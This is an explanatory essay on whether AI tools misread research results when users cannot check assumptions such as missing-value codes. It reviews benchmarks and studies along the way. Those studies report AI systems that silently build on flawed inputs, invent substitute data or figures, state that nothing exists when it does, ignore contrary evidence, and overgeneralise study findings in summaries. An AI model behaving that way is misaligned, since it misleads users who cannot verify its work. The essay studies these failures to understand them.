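# Whether AI tools misinterpret research results when their users cannot check the starting points

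## What a starting point is and how a wrong one becomes a wrong finding

People use AI tools to summarise published research and analyse data, including in fields where they could not do the work themselves. Most of these tools run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can write prose or computer code in response to plain-language requests. A manager with no statistical training can upload a staff survey and get charts, a significance test and a page of conclusions within minutes. Whether the conclusions hold depends on the calculations and on the assumptions the tool started from, for instance that the numbers in the file mean what they seem to mean. A user who cannot check these things has to trust them.

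### What the tools do with research

In the simplest use, someone pastes a paper into a chat or asks about a topic, and the model replies with a summary. Literature tools also search scholarly databases and attach citations to the answer. In "deep research", a mode that several chat products offer, the model plans a series of searches, reads many pages and writes a long report with references. Agents go furthest, opening the data file, writing and running analysis code, and using any error messages to revise the code until it works. In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to name the practice of analysing data by typing goals in ordinary language. Most of the 18 data-visualisation practitioners they interviewed used models for some of the work, such as cleaning data or sketching charts, and one reported leaving the analysis entirely to the model.

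AI use is common among researchers. Nearly half of the 10,480 researchers whom Springer Nature surveyed for *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) often use AI to gather information and edit text, mostly with general-purpose models. About 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that over half of their scientific messages were for reading and writing. The scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise.

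Those are scientists, who can presumably judge much of what they get back, but the people of most interest here are newcomers. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses Agrawal and colleagues' term "task opening" for when AI lets people without specialised training do a job that only specialists did before. Its example is data analysis in the social sciences. It also cites a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini in which data analysis and modelling accounted for 42%. None of these figures separates users who could have done the analysis themselves from those who could not.

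### Five kinds of starting point

A starting point is anything that an analysis or a summary takes as given. There are five kinds. The first is the data and their coding, the rules that tie each number to an answer. UK Biobank, a large British health database, stores "do not know" and "prefer not to answer" as ordinary numbers, usually -1 and -3. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a paper on a dementia risk score, had to blank out 3,994,257 such values across 1,336 variables before fitting a model. Deleting every negative number would also have removed real answers, because -10 means "less than a year" in some variables.

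The research question is also a starting point. "Do people who joined the programme report higher wellbeing?" calls for a description, while "Did the programme raise their wellbeing?" is about a cause and needs much stronger evidence. A tool can answer one when the user meant the other. An economist who worked with the research agent in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) wanted a descriptive analysis, but found that the agent kept making causal claims, which relied on stronger assumptions than are normal in such work. The economist had to correct the agent repeatedly to bring it back to description. A user who did not know the difference would have had no reason to correct it.

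Definitions are also starting points. A count of "recovered" patients depends on whether recovery means leaving hospital or having no symptoms. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) points out that even "missing value" has no agreed meaning across disciplines.

Every statistical method also has its own assumptions. The usual comparison of two averages assumes that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's. If the 400 people in a group are pupils from ten school classes, who share teachers and moods, that assumption is false, and the result will look more certain than it is. Users rarely see such assumptions written down.

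The last kind is the source claim, which is a statement in a paper, press release or web page that a summary repeats. A summary of five drug trials, for example, relies on each trial team having reported its results correctly.

A wrong starting point can lead to a misinterpretation, which here means a claim in the tool's output that the data or the study does not support. A misreading is an error by the user, who takes an output to state or prove more than it does. For example, if a tool correctly reports that people who walk more sleep better, and the user concludes that walking improves sleep, the user has misread the output.

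### A false gain of 3.9 points

Suppose a charity wants to know whether its programme improves wellbeing, which it measures on a scale from 0 to 100. It surveys 400 people who took part and 400 who did not. In fact, the mean, or average, score is 60 in both groups. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, is 15 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people in each group score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 45 and 75.

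In the programme group, 40 people skipped the question. The survey software wrote 99 in each of their cells, and the codebook, the document that lists what every number stands for, explains that 99 means "no answer". The charity's manager uploads the data file without the codebook. The tool treats 99 as a score, and a very happy one, so the programme group's mean becomes

(360 × 60 + 40 × 99) ÷ 400 = 63.9

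The other group has no gaps and stays at 60, which leaves an apparent gain of 3.9 points.

The next step is to see whether chance could explain a gap of that size. Two random samples from identical populations will rarely have exactly the same mean, and the standard error gives the typical size of the difference. It depends on the spread of the scores and the number of people. The forty 99s have stretched the programme group's standard deviation from 15 to about 18.4, so the standard error is

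√(18.4² ÷ 400 + 15² ÷ 400) ≈ 1.19 points

The gain is about 3.3 times as large as that, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large if the programme made no difference and every other assumption behind the test were true. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, and this one is well below that threshold. The manager reads that the programme raised wellbeing by 3.9 points (p = 0.001), a finding that is false even though every calculation is right.

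The error is hard to spot because 99 is a possible score. If the software had written 9999 instead, the programme group's mean would have been 1,053.9 on a scale that stops at 100, and the error would have been obvious. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) uses the term "disguised missing value" for a placeholder that falls inside the permitted range and looks valid. The false gain also depends on the missing scores all being in one group. If 40 scores had been missing from each group, both means would have risen to 63.9 and the false gain would have vanished, though both means would still have been wrong.

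A larger survey would not have helped, because it reduces only random error, and the false gain came from the gaps. With ten times as many people and the same share of gaps, the false gain would still be 3.9 points, while the standard error would shrink to about 0.4 and the p-value would become extremely small.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, including those about how people collected and handled the data. A very small p-value is a sign that some assumption may be false, and it doesn't show which. Here one was false, but the manager thinks it was "the programme made no difference" when it was actually "every number in this column is a wellbeing score".

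The manager could also misread p = 0.001 as a 99.9% chance that the programme works. That would be a mistake even with perfect data, because the p-value is calculated assuming that the programme does nothing. A review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), found misunderstandings of this sort in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers.

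### The same error in print

Something very close to this happened in 2015, with no AI involved. The sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham had published a study of 2,701 marriages, covered by newspapers in the United States and Britain, which found that divorce became more likely when the wife fell seriously ill, but not when the husband did. Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) describes the error behind this finding. One line of code counted a marriage as ended if a certain value for either spouse was not zero. The statistics program they used treats a blank as different from zero, so the code counted couples who had left the study as divorced.

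The paper reported that 32% of marriages ended in divorce. The corrected figure was 6%, according to Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015), and the link with wives' illness held only for heart problems. One clue to the error was that the original figures showed fewer than 1% of the marriages dropping out of a survey that followed older people for years, which is hard to believe. Senior colleagues had read the paper before submission, and it had gone through several rounds of peer review. I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown caught the error because they were studying divorce with the same survey and had their own estimate of 5%.

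Karraker and Latham retracted the paper and published a corrected one. The Institute for Social Research's *‘Til sickness do us part*, a news release about the research from before the correction, is still online and gives a divorce rate of 31%. An AI tool summarising web pages about illness and divorce could take that figure, the result of a coding error from a decade ago, as the starting point of a new summary.

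### The argument

Karraker and Latham were trained researchers, and they had a script that others could inspect. The worry about AI tools is that the same kind of error will now happen to people with neither advantage. An unskilled user, in what follows, is someone who could neither do the task unaided nor reliably judge whether it was done well. The label belongs to a person and a task together: a good cardiologist may be an unskilled user when it comes to survey data. The argument runs:

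1. AI tools often take their starting points as given.
2. A result built on a wrong starting point looks like any other result.
3. Noticing the fault takes competence that the unskilled user lacks.
4. Nothing else reliably catches it.

Therefore people believe, use and publish wrong interpretations.

The first premise is the easiest to test. Researchers can plant a fault in the input without warning the tool, then see whether it points out or repairs the fault. If tools usually do, the premise is false. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *RADAR* that the model o4-mini scored 100% on clean tables and 59% lower on tables with planted flaws, but that model is now old, and the premise has to be judged on newer ones.

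Wrong starting points often leave no sign that anyone could see, such as an error message, an impossible number or a plain warning in the answer, which supports the second premise. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly measurements that lacked column headings. The standard command treats the first row of data as headings, and joining the files then produces a table 260 times too large, without any error message. Bock's *The trap of data analysis* lists less noticeable faults, including a reversed scale and an ignored missing-value code, that leave a report looking perfectly professional.

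Users who cannot check a starting point may still see some sign that it is wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026) looked at 94 cases in which an agent's database search came back empty, and most of the answers carried some caution. However, 28% told the user without hedging that there was nothing to find when there was, and 12% contained a made-up figure.

The third premise can be tested by comparing skilled and unskilled users. It fails if unskilled users catch wrong starting points about as often as skilled ones do, or if the knowledge they need is trivial, perhaps a habit of asking how the file records a skipped question. Bock thinks it is far from trivial and credits his own ability to spot the tools' mistakes to 37 years of practice, though he also sells analysis software and so has a stake in the answer. His better point is that people do research to learn things they don't already know. Lin and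 Brown could tell that 32% was wrong because they already had a number, but someone who has no idea of a brand's market share cannot tell that 21% should have been 12%.

The fourth premise is false if most of the faults are found by a check that does not depend on the user's competence, such as an automatic rule, a second AI model or a reviewer. Simple rules catch some errors. In the case of the three files, a monitor that flags any table that grows more than fivefold stopped the error at once. Missing-value codes are harder to catch. *Beyond Reproducible Research* gives an example of a formal check that rejects any column containing -99, but the charity's file would pass it because its code is 99. A rule that removes every suspicious number can delete real data. *Reading the Data Back* (2026) shows one deleting a genuine 100 from a column of counts. On the charity's scale 99 is a possible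 score, and the only way to tell what it means is to check the codebook. So a rule may need exactly the information that the user failed to supply.

The conclusion can matter even if each premise holds only some of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that one dataset in ten has a serious fault, the tool misses half of these, the user misses 80% of what the tool let through, and all other checks miss 70% of the rest. Then 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028, so about 3 analyses in every 100 end in a false finding that somebody accepts. The argument would fail if any one of these rates were close to zero. But multiplying separately measured rates would probably give too low a figure, because a fault that gets past the tool by looking normal is likely to get past a reader too.

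## Whether AI tools question what they are given

The argument's first premise is that AI tools often accept their starting points without question. The premise is about what a tool does when nobody has warned it, because a model that can find a wrong number when asked may still build on that number in ordinary use. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by planting flaws in the input. They measure what they call premise critique, the ability to point out, unasked, that something in the input is wrong or contradictory.

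### Planted contradictions

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, define the ability formally. An input I is a pair (P, Q), where P is a set of premises and Q is a question that depends on them. The input is flawed if the premises contain an inaccuracy, an inconsistency or a contradiction. A valid critique is a piece of text that identifies a specific flaw and clearly explains it, and S(I) is the set of all valid critiques of that input. If O is the model's output, the model shows premise critique when

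Components(O) ∩ S(I) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one piece of the output is a valid critique.

In the paper's example, a library has 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but a later sentence puts the German share at 20%. A model fails if it answers "20 Spanish books", and it also fails if it adopts the second figure without comment and answers 15. To pass, it has to point out that the two German figures conflict. This standard is sensible for users who can't check the work, because they can't tell a silent correction from a silent mistake. But the definition is lenient in one respect, since a model that points out the flaw and then relies on it anyway still passes.

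The benchmark has 1,200 mathematics problems, from primary-school to competition level, with four kinds of flaw. In some problems, an added sentence contradicts the original facts. In others, the contradiction appears only after an inference. The rest contain an error in a worked solution, and the model has to either continue the solution or answer a further question about it. Each problem comes in three versions: sound, flawed, and flawed with an instruction to check the premises.

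The 15 models named the flaw in 4% to 41% of cases without the instruction and in 54% to 78% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4% to 74%, so it could have found most of the flaws it missed without the instruction. The task was easy in one respect, because the models were given all the information they needed to spot the flaw.

Telling the model to check what it is given is the obvious remedy, but it can also lead the model to dispute sound premises. The benchmark can't show how often this happens because it never pairs that instruction with a sound problem. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) measured how often models disputed both false and sound premises in everyday questions. Under an ordinary prompt, one model disputed none of the false premises. When told to challenge premises, it disputed 74% of the false ones and 57% of the sound ones, in one case wrongly objecting that Neosporin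 is not an antibiotic. If one question in ten had a false premise, only about 13% of that model's objections would be right. A user who knew the subject could discard the wrong objections, but an unskilled user couldn't tell which ones were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, disputed 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones, showing no ability to tell them apart. Larger models may well do better.

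### Newer models

In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions that combined text and images, such as a question about the anatomy of the skull attached to a geometry diagram. On average, the models pointed out the flaw in 33% of cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 32%, but when it did, its explanations scored 1.79 out of 2, so its weakness was in raising flaws rather than understanding them. Some models also identified the flaw in their intermediate reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a user who read only the answer would not learn about it.

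The leading models did better on *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of flawed requests for recommendations. A user might ask for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue has no information on type size. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each noticed between 58% and 60% of the flaws. Across all 11 models, the hardest requests were those that left out information the model needed, an omission that inexperienced users are likely to make.

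The highest score on any of these tests comes from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that string real technical terms together into nonsense. On the second version, published by the model-comparison platform Arena, clear pushback ranged from 2% for some models to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 reached 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so its lead calls for some caution. The same model scored 58% on the recommendation requests, which make sense but have nothing to support them. Most wrong starting points in research are of that kind, so a model that is very good at rejecting nonsense can still miss many of them.

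The test closest to actual data analysis is also the most discouraging. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions answerable from a set of spreadsheets and made them unanswerable by damaging the files, for example by removing a necessary column, giving two different columns the same heading, or inserting conflicting values for the same fact. A model got full marks for declining to answer or asking for clarification, and half marks for recognising the problem but still offering a speculative answer.

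GPT-5.5 had the best average score of the eight models, at 24%. Even if it had earned all of that through half marks, it would have recognised the problem in only 48% of cases, so it gave no valid warning in at least 52%. The models rarely detected conflicting values. They tended to find a calculation that would run and carry it out, perhaps with a plausible substitute for the missing column. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher, but only a very large improvement would make the first premise false for data files.

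Tools that fetch their own data also have trouble with outdated information. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents had to find India's current population, and their search results included a figure from the 2011 census. Three reported it as current, even though the results gave the year. The other two noticed the year and gave the latest figure.

### Impossible statistics among other sources

A summary usually draws on several sources, and a model has to decide how much to trust each. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models detect when one source's statistics are impossible. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a plausible method and gave either valid or impossible statistics.

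One of the impossible claims was a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, that was far too narrow. If 75% of 2,400 customers stay, the usual formula gives

75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 75% ± 1.7 percentage points

so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. The planted one ran from 74.97% to 75.03%, which would have required a sample of about 8 million.

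When the six models were asked for a statistical review of this claim by itself, each identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. A marketing example contained a subtler flaw, a p-value smaller than the test could produce, and no model caught it in more than 23% of trials. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a critical review from one of them was not evidence of a flaw.

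When the same models had to combine the four sources into one estimate, the flaw made little difference. Adding impossible statistics to a source's description of its method increased that source's influence on the estimate about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. In one thread, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49% with an absurdly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52–55%.

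Such remarks were uncommon. The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned even the easiest flaw, the narrow interval, in only 12% to 29% of trials. Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to tell valid from impossible numbers using the internal activity of two open models. The classifiers worked fairly well when a claim stood alone but did no better than chance when the model was combining sources. This suggests that the two models mostly weren't checking the numbers during synthesis, rather than spotting flaws and not mentioning them.

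A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had no meaningful effect, but a checklist naming the exact statistical checks did more. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure outright, the checklist cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and its reliance on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That term seems a little too strong for Opus, whose reliance fell about twice as far when the numbers were impossible, but most of the other models distinguished less between impossible and valid statistics. Someone who could write the checklist could probably find the flaw without the model.

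### Agents that disregard their own tests

An agent that starts from a wrong assumption may still be able to correct it, because its own results can contradict it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents respond to such contradictions in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, many of them in chemistry. In one task, the agent had to identify the ions in a simulated solution by running tests on a limited volume of it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b.

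In 68% of the runs, the agent ignored evidence it had obtained, and in only 26% did it revise a belief after contrary evidence. The low revision rate may partly reflect runs in which the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise. Both figures also rely on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, to classify each step. But agents had plenty to revise in the harder tasks. On the broadest version of the ion problem, even the best combination of model and agent software scored below 60%. Agents ignored evidence in 60% of runs on tasks of that kind, whose main purpose was to have them form and test hypotheses. Changing the agent software made little difference.

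This matters for data analysis because an odd result is often the only clue to a wrong starting point, as the implausibly low dropout rate was in the divorce study. A tool that runs the right check but doesn't act on the result is hardly better than one that never runs it, and may be worse for unskilled users, who could be reassured by seeing that a check took place.

### Why a model goes along with a wrong premise

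One suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to what its user seems to think or want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, think they see a predisposition of this kind in ChatGPT. They took 719 hypotheses from articles in nine marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. They used GPT-3.5, already an old model, in 2024 and GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, in 2025. The newer model matched the published result 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time when the study had failed to support the hypothesis.

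It isn't clear that agreeableness explains the low figure. For both percentages to hold, the studies must have supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76% too. Journals mostly print hypotheses that were supported, so a model trained on them would usually be right to answer "true" when it can't see the data. An unsupported hypothesis, unlike a contradiction, also contains no error that the model could detect. Under either explanation, a user who asked one of these models whether a business idea was sound would have learned very little from a yes.

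Sycophancy is also a poor explanation for the results with impossible statistics. The models followed whichever source looked rigorous, which Pradhan and Goley distinguish from deferring to the user. Arena suggests another cause: reasoning training rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so the model uses extra reasoning to construct an answer, not to check whether the question should be answered. That would explain why extended reasoning made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense. It would also explain the spreadsheet results, where models kept looking for a calculation that would run.

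If training is the cause, different training should help, and some evidence suggests it does. On BullshitBench, Anthropic's scores rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger gain than OpenAI's or Google's. In the test with images, models from the same family scored within 10 points of each other regardless of size, while the gap between families could exceed 30 points. So the first premise describes models as developers have trained them so far, and it could fairly quickly become false for some kinds of flaw.

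Better training won't supply facts that the model doesn't have. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had agents reuse neuroscience datasets and found that when they failed, it was seldom because their code wouldn't run. One typical mistake was assuming that a dataset followed a common convention when it didn't. The paper recommends publishing working analysis code with the data, so that an agent can see how the dataset's creators interpreted it.

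An AI tool can't resolve some data problems from the file alone. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) gives the example of a column of American postcodes that contains "19044-A". The entry is clearly malformed, but the right code may not be 19044. Two identical rows might be an accidental copy or two real emergency calls. Only someone who knows how the data came about can settle such cases, so the best a tool can do is ask. The paper's system includes a reviewing agent that can flag a repair as needing knowledge from outside the dataset.

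Developers' published guidelines call for roughly this behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to act, says that when a request is unclear they should make a sensible guess, state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It also says they should not change their view of the facts just to agree with the user. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, says Claude should volunteer information the user would want and flag a course of action that seems mistaken, while leaving the decision to the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about any others it notices.

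These guidelines are good for an unskilled user, who can at least ask someone else whether a stated assumption is right. But a model can only flag assumptions it has identified. If it treats a column of numbers as wellbeing scores without considering any alternative, it won't flag that interpretation as an assumption, so it can follow the guidelines fully and still mislead the user.

### Whether a model could catch the 99

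None of these benchmarks includes a numeric code that could be mistaken for a genuine answer, like the charity's 99. The closest is Gu and colleagues' test, which includes tables with obviously wrong entries such as -1 or 9999. Using code, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got the right answer for 55% of those tables, even though they had been told to watch for such faults. Newer models presumably do better.

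The charity's file does contain a clue, because 40 of the 400 people in the programme group score exactly 99. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 1,100 should. A plot would show an isolated spike near the top of the scale, and a model might well guess that 99 means a missing answer, since it is a common code for one. A habit of assuming the usual convention would help here, but the model would still need the codebook or the manager to confirm the guess.

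The tool would also have to look at the whole column. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reruns published analyses. Before the model writes the code, the system shows it only the column names and first five rows of the data. If the rows of the charity's file were in random order, the first five would contain no 99 about 77% of the time. But the system doesn't rely on those rows to find missing-value codes. It first has the model read the codebook and list the codes to exclude for each variable. A tool that has the codebook can catch the 99 by reading carefully, without having to infer its meaning from the data, so much depends on whether the tool asks for the codebook when the user hasn't supplied it.

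People who have the codebook often miss the same error. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, planted it in a data task for applicants to research posts at the World Bank. The applicants had to estimate a teaching programme's effect on test scores, and the data dictionary stated that 99 meant a missing score. For one group, leaving the 99s in made the programme look beneficial, as earlier studies had led them to expect. Among applicants in this group who had already shown that they could run a regression, only 7.8% noticed the problem at the first question it affected. For other applicants, leaving the 99s in made the programme look harmful. The surprise raised the detection rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The charity's manager sees a gain of 3.9 points,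 so has no surprising result to prompt a check.

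## How AI summaries change what a study found

An AI summary can mislead even when the trial was well run and the paper is accurate. It may extend the result to more people, conditions or times than the trial covered, an error called overgeneralisation. This is easy to miss because the broader sentence is usually shorter and clearer than the correct one.

### Three ways to widen a claim

Suppose a paper reports that in a trial of 240 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild insomnia, 54% of those who took an evening walk for eight weeks slept better, compared with 38% of those who did not.

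A summary can replace a study's numbers with a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category that doesn't say how many of its members it covers. "Evening walks improve sleep" and "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" are both generics. In the walking example, the generic leaves out the participants' age range, their insomnia, and the 46% of walkers who slept no better.

A summary can also keep the numbers and change only the tense, as in "54% of older adults with mild insomnia who take an evening walk sleep better." The present tense turns a description of the people in one trial into a prediction about everyone like them.

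Finally, a summary can turn a description into a recommendation, such as "Older adults with insomnia should take an evening walk." The trial doesn't justify that advice, because it didn't weigh the benefit against risks like falls in the dark or compare walking with other treatments.

### The study of 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for these three shifts in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles. For those articles, the researchers also had expert summaries written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for clinicians.

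Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if any of its conclusions was a generic claim, was in the present tense or recommended an action. A third coder checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the first two. The main score for each model was the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. The table shows the counts for the 100 medical abstracts when models were simply asked for a summary and when they were also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

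| Text | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

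The most quoted result, that some models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, covers three models: DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The low figure comes from DeepSeek with the plain request (46 minus 20) and the high figure from LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy request (93 minus 20). None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5, the latest GPT model in the study, did better than ChatGPT-4o.

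Asking for accuracy made summaries less accurate for every model given this instruction except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that. They also suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%, but many chat products don't let users change that setting.

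### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Among summaries of the full articles, the models' were more likely than the experts' to contain a generalised conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported it as five times. Most readers will wrongly take that to mean that five times as many of the models' summaries contained such a conclusion.

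The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 30% of the expert summaries were generalised. The calculation for the models is then

expert odds = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

model odds = 0.43 × 4.85 ≈ 2.08

model probability = 2.08 ÷ (1 + 2.08) ≈ 0.68

If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, 68% of the models' would be, a little over twice the experts' share. The study's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 3.06 to 7.70, would put the models' share between 57% and 77%. If the experts' share were 10%, the models' would be 35%. The odds ratio comes close to "five times as many" only when generalised summaries are rare.

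The figure also averages over very different models. Compared with the same expert summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. No Claude model was included in the comparison. The human-written summaries were also a narrow sample, because Journal Watch is written by specialists for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a university press office might exaggerate more.

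### Whether a broader sentence is an error

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measured how closely summaries kept to the wording of the originals, not whether they distorted the evidence. Abstracts are short and cautious by design. Readers expect some interpretation in a summary, and scientists generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get what is in the text.

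The paper's coding makes the objection stronger than Grawitch puts it. A generic is by definition in the present tense, and recommendations usually are too, so almost any of the three shifts also changes the tense. The paper breaks down the results by type of shift for the four older models. For each model and request, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense. In practice, the score therefore counts tense changes, some of which matter far more than others.

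Two of the paper's examples both counted as overgeneralisations but differ in seriousness. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which would mislead few readers. Another abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers" the risk. This turns an association into a cause, but it counted the same as the change of tense in the surgery summary.

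Some of the omissions were serious. A trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial tested two weekly doses, and the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described it as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

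Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, offer a way to decide which omissions matter. They write the value of a summary of length L as

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) ÷ C(L)

where R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, C is the attention that reading costs, and U is whether the reader can act on the text at all. Shortening a summary lowers the cost, so at first its value rises. But U stays near 1 only while the text still includes the conditions under which the finding holds. Below some threshold length it collapses, and the value collapses with it. The formula is a sketch of an argument and they have no measurements to fill it in.

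How much detail a summary needs depends on the reader and the question. Someone deciding whether to open a paper needs little more than the direction of the result, so "dulaglutide works in young people" may be enough. Someone writing a treatment guideline also needs the dose and the duration. Spitale and Germani worry that a summary made for the first purpose will be used for the second, with nothing in it to show what it was made for. They say this is a prediction and that nobody has yet tracked it happening.

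They also acknowledge, against their own case, that without an AI summary people would often read nothing at all. This is a good defence of a summary that gets the direction of a result right but loses some detail. It is weaker when the summary makes an unsupported recommendation, because someone who had read nothing would not have acted on it.

### Scientists and readers also widen claims

Of the 200 original abstracts in the study, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion, 88 of them among the 100 from multidisciplinary journals and only 20 among the medical ones. The models therefore had little room to widen the conclusions of the multidisciplinary abstracts, which is one reason to be careful about extending the results for medical abstracts to other fields. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalise from their samples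 automatically and often without meaning to, not because they have judged that the data allow it.

People also overgeneralize when they write about AI research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts of papers evaluating AI draw conclusions about AI as a class from tests of particular models. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's news item on Peters and Chin-Yee's study, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study counted broader conclusions and did not test whether they were false.

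Even an accurate summary can repeat an exaggeration from the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) found that abstracts outside the social sciences and humanities tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. Grawitch, by contrast, treats the abstract as the most conservative part of a paper. Thelwall's result needs some caution because an AI model rated the strength of the claims. If it is right, a tool that can read only the abstract starts from a claim that is already too strong.

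Readers can also interpret an accurately worded claim too broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, none with more than a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with higher degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

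With the wording held constant, psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about 0.5 points lower. People with higher degrees in other subjects did not clearly differ from laypeople, though there were only 39 of them. This suggests the caution comes from knowing the field rather than from advanced education in general.

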